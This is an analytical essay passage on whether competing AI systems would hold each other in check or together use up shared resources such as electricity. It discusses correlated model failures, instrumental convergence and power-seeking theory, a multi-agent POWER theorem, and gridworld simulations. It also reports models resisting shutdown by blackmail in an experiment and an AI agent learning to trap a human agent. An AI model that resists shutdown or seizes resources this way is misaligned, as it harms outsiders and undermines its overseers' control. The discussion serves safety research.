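The evidence on longer answers is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give very similar responses even to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objected that the earlier paper used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and these are naturally less alike than answers to the same request. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and the 2026 paper left open whether the hivemind is real.

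AIs that make the same mistakes can still be rivals. Two chess programs with the same blind spot still try to beat each other, and the calculator and the blocker would remain enemies even if they had learned from the same texts. Correlated errors are therefore a serious problem for exposure, since rivals may overlook the same faults, and for defence, since they may have the same weaknesses. They matter less for deterrence, which mainly requires that the rivals have something to lose and can hurt each other. They are also weak evidence on whether AIs' goals would go wrong together, a question the blackmail experiment addresses better.

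### Building in diversity

One reply to Amodei is that AIs are similar partly because of developers' choices, and developers could make them differ on purpose. Drexler's plan relies on this. Drexler agrees that independent checks require diverse systems and expects diversity to come naturally when systems have separate, specialised tasks. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, also argue for diverse groups of AI agents, but for scientific discovery rather than safety.

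Buying models from several companies helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines the use of AI to write, defend and test software, reviews two relevant studies. In one, Ron and colleagues had AI agents write three versions of a program and took the majority result, which cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, Nogueira and colleagues found that combining models made their failures less correlated, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent. The size of the improvement depended heavily on which models they combined.

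A company's name is a poor guide to which models differ. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model from Google's Gemma family and a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Pairing a model that was reluctant to commit with a decisive one helped. The combination with the least similar errors improved accuracy by 10 points, and the one with the most similar errors by 3. The experiment compared only six arrangements, so the results are suggestive at best.

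Retraining the same model with different random starting numbers helps even less. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tried this with two models that judged other models' answers. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second judge added only as much as 0.11 of an independent judge. But in the same study, removing a single group of similar judges would have corrected 150 of the 319 verdicts that the majority got wrong.

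All this suggests choosing AIs by how they behave. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring the relationships between models directly and testing whether these predict the failures that matter. A company picking three models to check its software could do this, but it would be much harder for a whole society, where nobody picks the rivals and each developer has a reason to copy whatever works best for the others. Schaeffer and colleagues found that using different prompts makes responses more varied. This is easy to do, but more varied wording doesn't show that the underlying failures differ.

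### Attack against defence

Even a large majority of good AIs may not be enough if attacking is much easier than defending. Suppose defenders protect 1,000 computer systems and an attack on any one has a 0.1% chance of getting through. An attacker that tries all 1,000 has about a 63% chance of at least one success. How much this matters depends on the damage a single success does. A society can survive the theft of one company's data but might not survive the release of one engineered disease. Amodei worries most about biology because the potential destruction is so large and defence so difficult. There may also be many attackers. If a million copies of an AI are running and one in 10,000 goes wrong, 100 copies have gone wrong.

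Defenders have better prospects in software. A defender can look for flaws before releasing a program and can repair a flaw for every user at once. If the attacker and the defender use similar AIs, correlated errors may even help the defender, since the attacker will tend to overlook the flaws the defender missed. Drexler notes that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of certain security properties, and even a cleverer attacker can't refute a proof. But such a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify, and it doesn't stop an attacker from deceiving the people who use the system.

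*Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives less encouraging evidence. It cites a study by Tihanyi and colleagues in which nine models from several companies made broadly the same coding errors, so an attacker that learned to exploit software written by one company's AI could probably reuse much of the method on software written by another's. Using several AIs as defenders doesn't fully solve this, because an input designed to get past one AI checker may get past others too, and corrupted text in a shared source of training data can affect them all. The drop from 387 failures to 131 in Ron and colleagues' experiment is impressive for ordinary reliability, where failures happen more or less by accident, but an attacker can search for one of the 131 that remain.

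These studies examine components of defence rather than a contest between attacking and defending AIs, so they don't show which side is ahead. They do weaken the assumption that good AIs will win because there are more of them. LeCun answers that the good side should also stay ahead in ability, and Drexler that it should prepare first and with far greater resources. Both answers are more plausible for computer security than for biology, and both require the defenders to have a lead, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that rivals are comparably strong.

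### Who the checks protect

Rivals can hold each other in check while harming someone else. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took part of Poland, partly so that none of the three would gain on the others. By 1795, after two more partitions, they had taken all of it while keeping their shares of power in balance. Similarly, the branches of government under the US Constitution checked each other from the start, but slavery remained legal in much of the country until 1865.

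Stopping a rival can be dangerous to bystanders. Foresight Institute warns that if a government or an AI believes another will soon be able to take over the world, it has an interest in destroying that rival first. This holds even if the takeover is impossible, and several of the parties that might believe in it have nuclear weapons. Deterrence may prevent such a war most of the time, but outsiders could still suffer when it fails.

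Drexler's plan does the most for outsiders, because its security services are supposed to be impartial and to protect everyone from physical attack. But Drexler leaves open how the major powers would agree on such services, and he acknowledges that crude versions might need strict limits on what people can own or do. Protection from attack also wouldn't stop an AI from buying up the electricity a town needs.

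Brin says accountability works among people because it lets victims confront those who prey on them, and nobody cares more about stopping a predator than its victims. Rival AIs would guard against becoming each other's victims, but they would have no such motive to expose harm to a town unless someone rewarded them. Brin proposes rewarding them with computing power. If an AI that computes digits of pi exposed the misdeeds of one that breaks into other machines, it might receive that AI's chips. The chips would then compute pi instead of breaking into machines, but they would draw just as much electricity.

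## The argument that agents with opposed goals seek the same means

Two AI systems can compete for electricity even if their goals are compatible. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both. But painting and cutting both take energy, and if either project could fail for lack of it, the two people will probably conflict. No world could satisfy both the calculator and the blocker, but they too compete for the same power stations.

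People who think that rival efforts add up generalize from cases like these, and their argument has four premises. The first is that some means, such as energy, help with almost any final goal. The second is that capable agents will therefore pursue those means, and the third is that they will keep doing so well past modest amounts. The fourth is that the agents all draw on the same total, so whatever one takes leaves less for everyone else.

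The first two premises go back to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Bostrom's 2012 paper. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, summarize Omohundro's view as a prediction that most highly capable AI systems, whatever their design, would have incentives to protect themselves, keep their goals and acquire resources. Bostrom refined this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He combines the two premises, saying that because certain means would help with many goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Most of the critics accept some form of the first claim but dispute that the second follows from it.

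### Whether some means help almost any goal

Omohundro and Bostrom argued mainly from examples. Turner and colleagues instead count goals. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or stay on, and if it stays on it can bring about outcome A or outcome B. Its goal gives the three possible results the values 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six such goals:

| Value of being off | Value of A | Value of B | Better choice |
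|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is better for four of the six goals. Swapping the values of "off" and A turns any goal that favours switching off into one that favours staying on, and two different goals never turn into the same one. So at least as many goals favour staying on as switching off. The goals that rank B highest also favour staying on, and the swap produces none of them, so the goals that favour staying on are the majority. If staying on gave access to 99 outcomes instead of two, it would be better for 99 goals in every 100.

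Turner and colleagues prove versions of this for environments in which an agent makes many choices in a row. When an agent cares about its average reward over the long run, avoiding a state it can never leave is optimal for most goals. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive would be optimal under most ways of assigning points to situations, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

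They also define POWER, which measures how well an agent in a given position could do on average over many possible goals. If the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent stuck with one outcome can expect a value of 1/2, while an agent that can pick the better of two can expect 2/3.

The counting depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, which is the basis of an objection by Thorstad (2026) in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In one state it might count one sheep, in another two. If ten such states replaced "off" in the example above, 10 in every 12 goals would favour Dreamland over staying in the world. Anyone who trusts the counting should then conclude that developers can make AI safe by telling it about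 Dreamland. Replying that no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting means giving up the assumption that all the goals are equally likely, which the original result relied on.

This criticism of the counting seems right, but it mostly doesn't affect the ordinary argument that energy is useful. People believe energy is useful because they can see that painting, cutting, computing and breaking into machines all use it. Few believe it because they have counted the outcomes it leads to.

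Power is harder to defend than energy as a means that agents with opposed goals would both seek. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of an agent's options by power could predict what agents with unknown goals would tend to choose. The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence over four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

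An easy-to-please agent, with three perfect outcomes and one it can't stand, gets everything it wants from the first option but only 5/6 of it from the second. A hard-to-please agent, with only one outcome worth having, gets 1/3 of what it wants from the first option and 1/2 from the second. The two agents prefer different options, so neither option gives more power in a sense that both would act on.

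### From useful to pursued

Having a billion dollars would help most people with most of their goals, but few people try to become billionaires. Gallow uses this example in *Instrumental Divergence* to separate the claim that resources would be valuable to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Bostrom's wording combines the two, but the second also depends on the effort required, the chance of failure and what else the agent could do with its time.

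A common reply is that a superintelligent system could get anything with only minor drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever the agent would rather avoid, so nobody can know that the drawbacks for an AI are minor without knowing what it wants. This is true of some drawbacks, such as losing time it could spend calculating pi. The answer is less convincing for the effort and risk of getting a resource, which greater ability should usually reduce.

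Thorstad also argues that an agent with several goals may reject a useful means to some of them because it conflicts with others. Thorstad could use money for many things but wouldn't rob a bank, even if certain of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. Thorstad therefore distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough that success would permanently disempower humanity. Each claim needs more support than the one before, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments for AI catastrophe don't establish the third.

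Even if most possible goals would lead an agent to seek the same means, it doesn't follow that a trained AI system will probably have one of those goals. If we swapped around the values that Thorstad places on helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, most of the resulting value systems would be criminal. That doesn't make Thorstad likely to be a criminal, because people don't acquire values at random from their upbringing, and AI systems don't acquire goals at random from training. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good goals, but add that goals without bad incentives may be hard to specify.

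Gallow goes further and grants that an AI's desires are random. In the model, every complete way the world could turn out gets a random value, independent of the others. Gallow then proves that in any one-off choice between two options, a rational agent is equally likely to prefer either, so it is as likely to leave a power station alone as to seize it.

Biases appear once there are at least three options. An option whose result is certain gets a single random value, which may be very high or very low. An option that could lead to many results gets an average of many random values, which will usually be middling. The more predictable option is therefore more likely to rank first, and also more likely to rank last. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent picks the most predictable of three options 38% of the time and the others 33% and 29%.

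When the agent makes a series of choices, Gallow finds two more biases, one towards keeping its present desires and one towards options that leave it more choices later. The second fits the results of Turner and colleagues. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources.

Much of this disagreement depends on what a typical goal looks like. Gallow's random agent cares about everything, including whether the town's lights are on, and is as likely to want them on as off. The calculator cares only about digits, so it is indifferent between two worlds with the same number of digits, however different they are for the town. The worry about side effects depends on such indifference, which has practically no chance of arising in Gallow's model.

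Real AI systems probably fall somewhere between the two. A user's task, like the calculator's goal, concerns very little of the world. But training also gives a model preferences about many things outside the task, and developers try to make those preferences favour people.

Sharadin (2024) questions the same step by asking what it takes for a means to "promote" a goal. Sharadin considers two accounts of promotion and argues that accepting either one weakens the case for the alarming conclusions.

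Other work concerns whether agents would resist changes to their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. This contradicts Bostrom and is in tension with Gallow's bias towards keeping present desires. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) accepts that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to resist further training, but describes a way to rebuild nearly any goal so that the AI accepts changes, without making it worse at its work. If this works in practice, developers could remove at least one convergent goal. Neither result has much bearing on electricity use, because an AI that lets people change its goal later may still use as much power as it can in the meantime.

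Rivals also make it more dangerous to pursue power. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, which almost any agent would want. It may predict rather little in a complex multipolar world, where seeking power is risky and closes off other desirable options. This weakens the prediction that the calculator will try to conquer the world while the blocker is watching. It has much less effect on the prediction that the calculator will buy another hundred megawatts, because that purchase doesn't threaten anyone's position very much and may go unnoticed.

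### How much is enough

Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer the clearest formal argument that an agent will keep taking resources. They divide the universe into regions and ask when an agent would leave alone a region it doesn't care about.

The example is a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. An agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0.

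Suppose the calculator wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which holds 0000, and doesn't care about the town's region, which holds 0101. If it used only its own region, it would have to burn two cells to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns the town's four cells instead, it can turn all four of its own into 1s. Its region becomes 1111 and the town's becomes XXXX.

Under the general theorem, every optimal plan takes something from a region if the agent doesn't care about the region, gains more resources from it than it uses up taking them, and can use the extra resources to do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. A little concern for the region doesn't protect it when the agent can gain more elsewhere. If the agent would lose at most 10 units of value by ruining the region, it will do so for a gain of 11.

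Even an agent that cares strongly about the town's region may not help the people there if it wants the wrong thing. If it wants 1s there as well as elsewhere, it will burn or convert the region's 0s until at most one 0 remains, destroying the pattern 0101 that the people's lives depended on.

The stripping stops when the agent runs out of uses for energy. If the calculator's own region started as 0111, it would need to burn only one of the town's cells and would gain nothing by burning the other three. So the result depends on the agent having a goal that more energy always helps achieve, such as "compute as many digits as possible". Gallow's example of a goal without this property is fetching a quart of milk as soon as possible. An agent with that goal has no use for advanced technology or a hoard of resources, and acquiring them would only delay the milk.

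Supporters of the thesis reply that even an agent with a modest goal can use more resources to become more certain of achieving it, like the AI that builds a Dyson sphere to keep checking on one coin. But the gains shrink quickly. If an agent has an 8% chance of failure and each extra megawatt halves it, the first megawatt removes 4 percentage points and the fifth removes a quarter of a point. Unless electricity is free to the agent and it doesn't mind taking it from the town, it will stop fairly soon.

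The theorem also assumes an agent that finds and follows the best possible plan. Grace doubts that useful AI systems will be much like this, and describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat. A slightly more capable version also opens and closes the windows. Far along the spectrum is a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. Many systems could be what Grace calls weak pseudo-agents, which are good at producing some result but don't look for every new way to produce it.

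Grace also expects customers to want something short of a maximizer. Employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules over people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. And a company that can't state its goals exactly has reason to avoid an AI that takes them to extremes.

But Grace adds that customers will probably choose more goal-directed systems than would be best for society, because some of the side effects fall on other people. Commercial pressure therefore protects customers more than it protects outsiders. The company that runs the calculator notices if the calculator empties the company's bank account, but has less reason to notice if it raises the town's electricity price.

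The evidence that agents would seek more than a modest amount of energy is weaker than the evidence that energy is useful to them. The case that they would seek more is strongest when their goals are open-ended, such as calculating more digits or gaining more profit or market share. Many of the organizations that would use an AI already have such a goal, so the AI doesn't have to invent one.

### Whether the agents draw on the same total

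Agents don't always have to divide power among themselves, as the researcher with the cancer cure showed. Tarsney suggests that they do, at least in part, when they want different things and won't defer to one another. One of them then has the power to get its way only if the others can't stop it.

Electricity is simpler, since two machines can't use the same megawatt-hour even if they agree about everything. People dispute whether it is scarce enough to matter. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They agree that sunlight may be easier to collect in the asteroid belt and computers easier to cool in space. But an agent with a use for all the energy it can get would collect it both there and on Earth. We should expect it to leave the Earth alone only if we think taking the Earth's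 resources would use up more than it gained. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it stores about 100 million more.

Others have argued that trade and cooperation are convergent means too, so intelligent agents would become ethical to benefit from them. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades with a region only while trading gets it more than taking would. Such trade can benefit both sides for years, but it lasts only while the weaker side has something the stronger side can't take using fewer resources than trading would.

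In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make the most hopeful argument about shared resources. They imagine someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake and who has run out of cocoa powder. This baker won't care if the oven melts once the cake is done, but would be foolish to melt it, or smash the eggs, while fetching the cocoa. Fetching cocoa is an instrumental goal, so the baker has reason not to wreck the other things the cake requires.

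If the baker works in a restaurant with other chefs who all want it to succeed, every chef needs clean plates, counter space and money, so these are convergent means. A chef who cared only about one cake might grab all the plates, but one who bakes the cake for the sake of the restaurant will leave plates for the others, clean more if there is time, and put the eggs back where everyone expects them. Because these chefs share a goal, needing the same means makes them more considerate.

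Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this consideration for others extends only to people who share the final goal. The chef might be happy to ruin the day of a taxi driver in another city. Likewise, the calculator has reason to avoid wrecking its own other plans, but no reason to leave chips for the blocker. In a conflict, it may even have reason to deprive the blocker of chips, since the blocker could use them to attack it. The town, like the taxi driver, doesn't share the final goal of either the calculator or the blocker, so neither has this reason to spare it.

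Wentworth and Lorell propose building an AI with only instrumental goals and no final goal. Such an AI would try not to obstruct access to the means that most agents need, whoever those agents were. It would also make its behaviour easy for others to predict and check. If this works, instrumental convergence becomes a reason for restraint, because an AI that left energy, money and freedom of action to others would avoid most ways of obstructing anyone. They present this as a research direction, and nobody has yet shown how to specify or train such an AI. It would also have to coexist with AIs that do have final goals and would benefit from the resources it left unused.

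### What present models do

There is much more published evidence from 2025 and 2026 that models resist losing their autonomy than that they gather money or computing power to use later. The models in the blackmail experiment that Amodei describes resisted being switched off. Instrumental convergence would predict this, since a model that is off can't finish its task. But we would expect the same from a model that had learned from many stories in which people and machines fight to survive, so the behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

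In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the researcher Max Harms argues that nearly every training run rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down, alongside whatever their developers meant to teach. This is plausible for long tasks, where a model that gives up early or runs out of resources will usually score worse. But the claim is Harms's interpretation of how training works, not a measurement of what models have learned.

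Thorstad draws the opposite lesson from a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Thorstad asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model need not read an instruction as literally as in the old examples. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do with tools, a long task and an obstacle in its way, because the models that resorted to blackmail could presumably also have explained why blackmail is wrong.

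### How strong the thesis has to be

The claim that rivals' efforts add up assumes less about each agent than arguments about an AI takeover do, because no single agent has to seek enough power to disempower anyone. Thorstad's bank robber and world dictator are extreme cases. A thousand systems can together take a town's electricity even if none of them would go as far as robbing a bank.

The argument doesn't require most agents to want more than they have, because agents that take nothing don't return what others take. Suppose that 10,000 agents each decide whether to draw an extra megawatt. If each tosses a coin, they draw about 5,000 extra megawatts in total. If only one in 20 wants the extra power, they still draw about 500.

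A bias matters more when some agents push the other way, for example by defending the town's supply. Suppose each agent either takes a megawatt from the town or secures one for it, and that 51% take and 49% secure. With ten agents, the town's expected loss is 0.2 megawatts and the typical variation due to chance is about 3, so knowing the bias barely helps predict the outcome. With a million agents, the expected loss is 20,000 megawatts and the typical variation is about 1,000. This assumes that the agents decide independently, as in the arrow model.

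When there are many independent agents, a mere bias can be enough, but it must be a bias towards taking the resource. The biases Gallow describes, towards predictable results and later choices, don't guarantee that. Rationality alone may not produce such a bias, in which case it would have to come from the goals AI systems actually have.

The "adding up" claim therefore depends on a fairly specific version of the thesis. Enough of the agents must have goals that they could further with more of some scarce resource, they must care too little about outsiders to leave it alone, and they must gain more than they lose by taking it. Agents that actively protect the resource must be too few or too weak to offset what the others take. These conditions don't follow from intelligence, but they could all hold for AI systems that businesses set to work on open-ended goals, even if each system were quite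 restrained compared with the calculator.

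## How one agent's power changes another's: a theorem and simulations

If the calculator takes control of another power station, it can do more. That may reduce what the blocker can do, depending on how the two are connected, and it may affect the town in yet another way. To compare these effects, we need a measure of each agent's power that accounts for the others' behaviour. Turner and colleagues designed a measure called POWER for a single agent, and later work extended it to several agents.

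### POWER for one agent

For a single choice, POWER is the value of the best available option, averaged over the possible goals. When an agent makes many choices in a row, the definition also needs a discount factor, γ (gamma), which is a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step from now counts γ times as much as the same reward now, so a low γ means a short-sighted agent. The full formula is:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over goals of (*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*))

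Here *s* is the agent's situation and *V*(*s*) is the total discounted reward that the best plan would earn from there. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s*, because the agent had no control over it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so that the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can stay in one room as long as it likes, or visit a second room and come straight back. If each room's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent's POWER in the first room is (2/3 + γ/2) ÷ (1 + γ). This is 0.65 for a short-sighted agent with a γ of 0.1, and 0.58 for a far-sighted one with a γ of 0.99. Without the second room, it would be 0.5 for both. The second room adds less for the far-sighted agent because an agent can spend only every other step there, and this limit matters more to an agent that gives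 later steps more weight.

The result depends on which goals go into the average. If the only possible goal were to be switched off, being off would give an agent the most POWER.

### POWER for several agents

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021) uses the example of a team project to extend the definition of POWER to settings with several agents. (midco and TurnTrout are the usernames of Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, who supervised the research.) How much you can achieve in the project depends on your teammates. You have as much POWER as you could hope for if they carry out every instruction you give, but very little if they smash your laptop.

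Turner at first thought of power as what a player could get despite everyone else's best efforts to stop it. The definition they settled on instead takes the other players' strategies as they are, and asks how well a player could do by changing only its own:

POWER(*i*) = average over *t* of (the maximum over *a* of *f*(*t*, *a*, σ₋ᵢ))

In this formula, *t* is player *i*'s goal, *a* is a move it could make, σ₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies, and *f* is player *i*'s expected payoff. Since the formula uses player *i*'s best move rather than the one it actually makes, a player's POWER depends on how the others play and not on how well it plays itself.

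The theorem concerns constant-sum games. If the payoffs always add to *c*, the players' POWER adds to at least *c*, and it adds to exactly *c* only at a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short:

sum of POWER ≥ sum of the payoffs the players actually expect = *c*

Each player's POWER is at least as large as its expected payoff, because it could keep playing as it does now. The players' total POWER equals their total expected payoff, *c*, only if no player could do better by changing its own strategy, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. When total POWER exceeds *c*, the difference is the total payoff the players lose through their own mistakes.

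In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match; otherwise the second wins. If the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, then *c* is 1.

| First player shows | Second player shows | First player's POWER | Second player's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always heads | Heads or tails at random | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
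| Heads or tails at random | Heads or tails at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When both always show heads, the first player wins every time, but the second could win every time by switching to tails. Both therefore have a POWER of 1, although only one can win. If the second player starts choosing at random, its POWER stays the same and the first player's falls by half. Two beginners playing chess also both have high POWER, since a good player could take over either side and win.

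From this, midco and TurnTrout suggest that in multiplayer games generally, one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense, and more so as the players get better. They call this principle power-scarcity.

The commenter adamShimi found the theorem "pretty obvious", since playing a constant-sum game better always leaves the others less room. Turner replied that proving the intuition with the same notion of power as the single-agent results was exciting. The theorem also hadn't been obvious to Turner, who had expected the sum to stay the same however people played and at first didn't believe the result. After rereading the proof, adamShimi became a bit more enthusiastic.

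Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected that total POWER is highest when everyone plays badly, though this makes nobody better off. He suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought this would be misleading because it would make a quantity that varies look constant.

The critics seem right that the theorem teaches us little new about constant-sum games. Kokotajlo's point also matters for how we read it. In matching pennies, the sum of POWER falls from 2 to 1 while the prize stays the same, so a falling sum means that the players have stopped leaving each other openings to exploit, not that anyone has used up a resource.

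Most rivalries aren't constant-sum, and for other games power-scarcity is only a conjecture. midco and TurnTrout suspect that POWER isn't scarce at all when all the players have the same goal. Even then, the players would have to coordinate. If two friends both go to the worse of two cafés, neither can do better by switching alone, so each has less POWER than if both had gone to the better one.

For the games in between, a follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, looks for a way to measure how far the players' goals agree. One candidate is the covariance of their payoffs, which shows whether the payoffs rise and fall together. But if each player always makes the same move, the payoffs never vary and the covariance is zero, however well the players' interests match. The post proposes a better measure but leaves its relation to POWER-scarcity for later work.

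### Two agents with unrelated goals

Simulations can test agents whose goals are neither identical nor exactly opposed. Harris and simonsdsuo (Simon Suo's username) ran a series of these at Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded, and reported them in *Instrumental convergence* (2022). In the simulations, two agents move around a grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI.

Each agent gets a random goal, which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every arrangement of the two agents' positions. The human agent learns the best way to pursue its goal while the AI agent moves at random, as if nobody had built the AI yet. The experimenters then freeze the human agent's behaviour and let the AI agent learn the best response to it. They repeat this for many pairs of goals and average how well each agent does from each starting arrangement. This average is the agent's POWER, though in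 a looser sense than before, because the human agent's behaviour stays fixed even when it no longer suits the situation.

The first grid had 3 × 3 cells. The agents could share a cell, so there were 9 × 9 = 81 arrangements. If the two agents' POWER is negatively correlated across these arrangements, those that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

When the agents had identical goals, the correlation was 1. The human agent had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI agent was in the centre (0.921) than when their positions were swapped (0.914), because the AI agent was better at pursuing their shared goal. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation was about −0.5. The human agent had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI agent was in a corner with few places to go. The AI agent's POWER hardly depended on where the human agent was.

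The agents could walk through each other, but they still conflicted because each agent's goal depended on both agents' positions. If each goal had depended only on the agent's own position, neither agent could have helped or hindered the other, and the correlation would have been zero. The experiment therefore models a different kind of dependence from competition for chips or electricity.

The experimenters also mixed the two cases, giving the agents identical goals some of the time and unrelated goals otherwise. The correlation in POWER stayed negative until the correlation between goals reached about 0.2, which meant that about one pair of goals in five was identical. A different way of mixing would give a different figure. Correlation is also a crude measure of agreement between goals. An AI and a human could agree about almost every arrangement, but if the AI's favourite was the human's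 least favourite, the AI would still steer towards it.

### Blocking the corridor

The second grid was a maze with 31 open cells. Here the goals were always unrelated, and the experimenters varied how far ahead the agents looked (set by γ) and whether they could share a cell. With a γ of 0.1, a reward one step later counts a tenth as much, while with a γ of 0.99, a reward 69 steps away still counts half as much. Agents that couldn't share a cell could block each other's way. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER.

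| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule against sharing a cell eased the conflict between short-sighted agents and made it worse between far-sighted ones.

The rule put short-sighted agents at a disadvantage when they were next to each other, because each then had one less direction to move in. When the AI agent was beside the human agent in a corridor, the rule reduced the human agent's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640. When the AI agent was further away at a junction, the human agent's POWER barely changed, from 0.653 to 0.651. The AI agent also had less POWER when the two were adjacent, so their interests aligned in this respect.

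The far-sighted AI agent could use the same rule against the human agent. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and an agent standing at the exit can trap another inside. The AI agent's POWER was highest in exactly the arrangements where it was close enough to do this, and the human agent's POWER was low there. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly as they raised γ above about 0.9. Below that, being able to trap the human agent made no visible difference to the AI agent's POWER.

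All four correlations come from one maze, and a difference of about 0.1 might not show up in another. The blockade is more convincing because we can see how it works and why only an agent that plans far ahead would value it.

Harris concludes that, at least in the settings tested, agents whose final goals don't compete still tend, on average, to compete over the situations they pass through on the way to those goals. Harris calls this direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. The experiments support the claim that such agents often oppose each other over share, meaning who gets the better position. They are weaker evidence that the agents' efforts combine to disadvantage anyone else, because the grid contains no one else and nothing the agents can use up.

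An average correlation can also hide exceptions. Two friends who play Minecraft together may mostly benefit from each other's building, so their POWER is positively correlated overall, but a block of gold that one of them mines is no longer available to the other. In the maze, short-sighted agents were mostly in conflict but still shared an interest in staying apart.

The setup also favors the AI agent, which knows exactly how the human agent will behave, while the human agent never adapts. This is a reasonable picture of an AI that learns vastly faster than people do, but not of two rival AIs, which would each adapt to the other. The setup can't show what happens when agents are unsure about each other, either. A reader of the experiments imagined two agents that want to build exactly the same house but can't see inside each other's minds. Each might protect itself and stockpile materials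 to make sure the house gets built, and the two could end up fighting over them. If so, rivals with poor information could come into conflict even where these simulations would predict perfect harmony.

### Agents on a more equal footing

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, put neither agent ahead of the other. They used empowerment, an older measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable results has 3 bits of empowerment, whichever results it prefers. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise that obscures its own influence, and the method finds a Nash equilibrium.

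In one simulation, an elastic tendon connected the tips of two pendulums, and each agent could turn only its own hinge. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, while the tendon restrained the weaker agent's pendulum. When the agents had similar strength, they could sometimes cooperate to get both pendulums upright. Each then had a lot of empowerment, but generally less than a dominant agent would have had, so each would usually still gain by becoming dominant.

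The other simulation had 125 agents moving in a flock. Normally each agent in such a model turns to match its neighbours, and soon they all head the same way, with little individual control over their direction. When each agent instead maximized its own control over its heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and the average movement was close to zero.

This is a useful warning about the arrow model. All 125 agents had the same kind of goal, but each agent's goal was to control its own heading, so their efforts could not add up in a shared direction. However, the simulated agents don't consume anything. If they had been birds feeding on the same field, their headings would have made no difference to the field.

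These agents are still much simpler than strategic rivals. The calculation of empowerment uses an equilibrium, but each agent chooses its next move as if the others were about to do nothing.

### When helping one person disempowers another

An outsider can lose power even if there is only one AI and it is trying to help someone. Researchers simulated this on 5 × 5 grids containing walls, movable boxes and three agents: a user, the user's assistant and a bystander. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and pursue it. Neither kind of training took the bystander into account.

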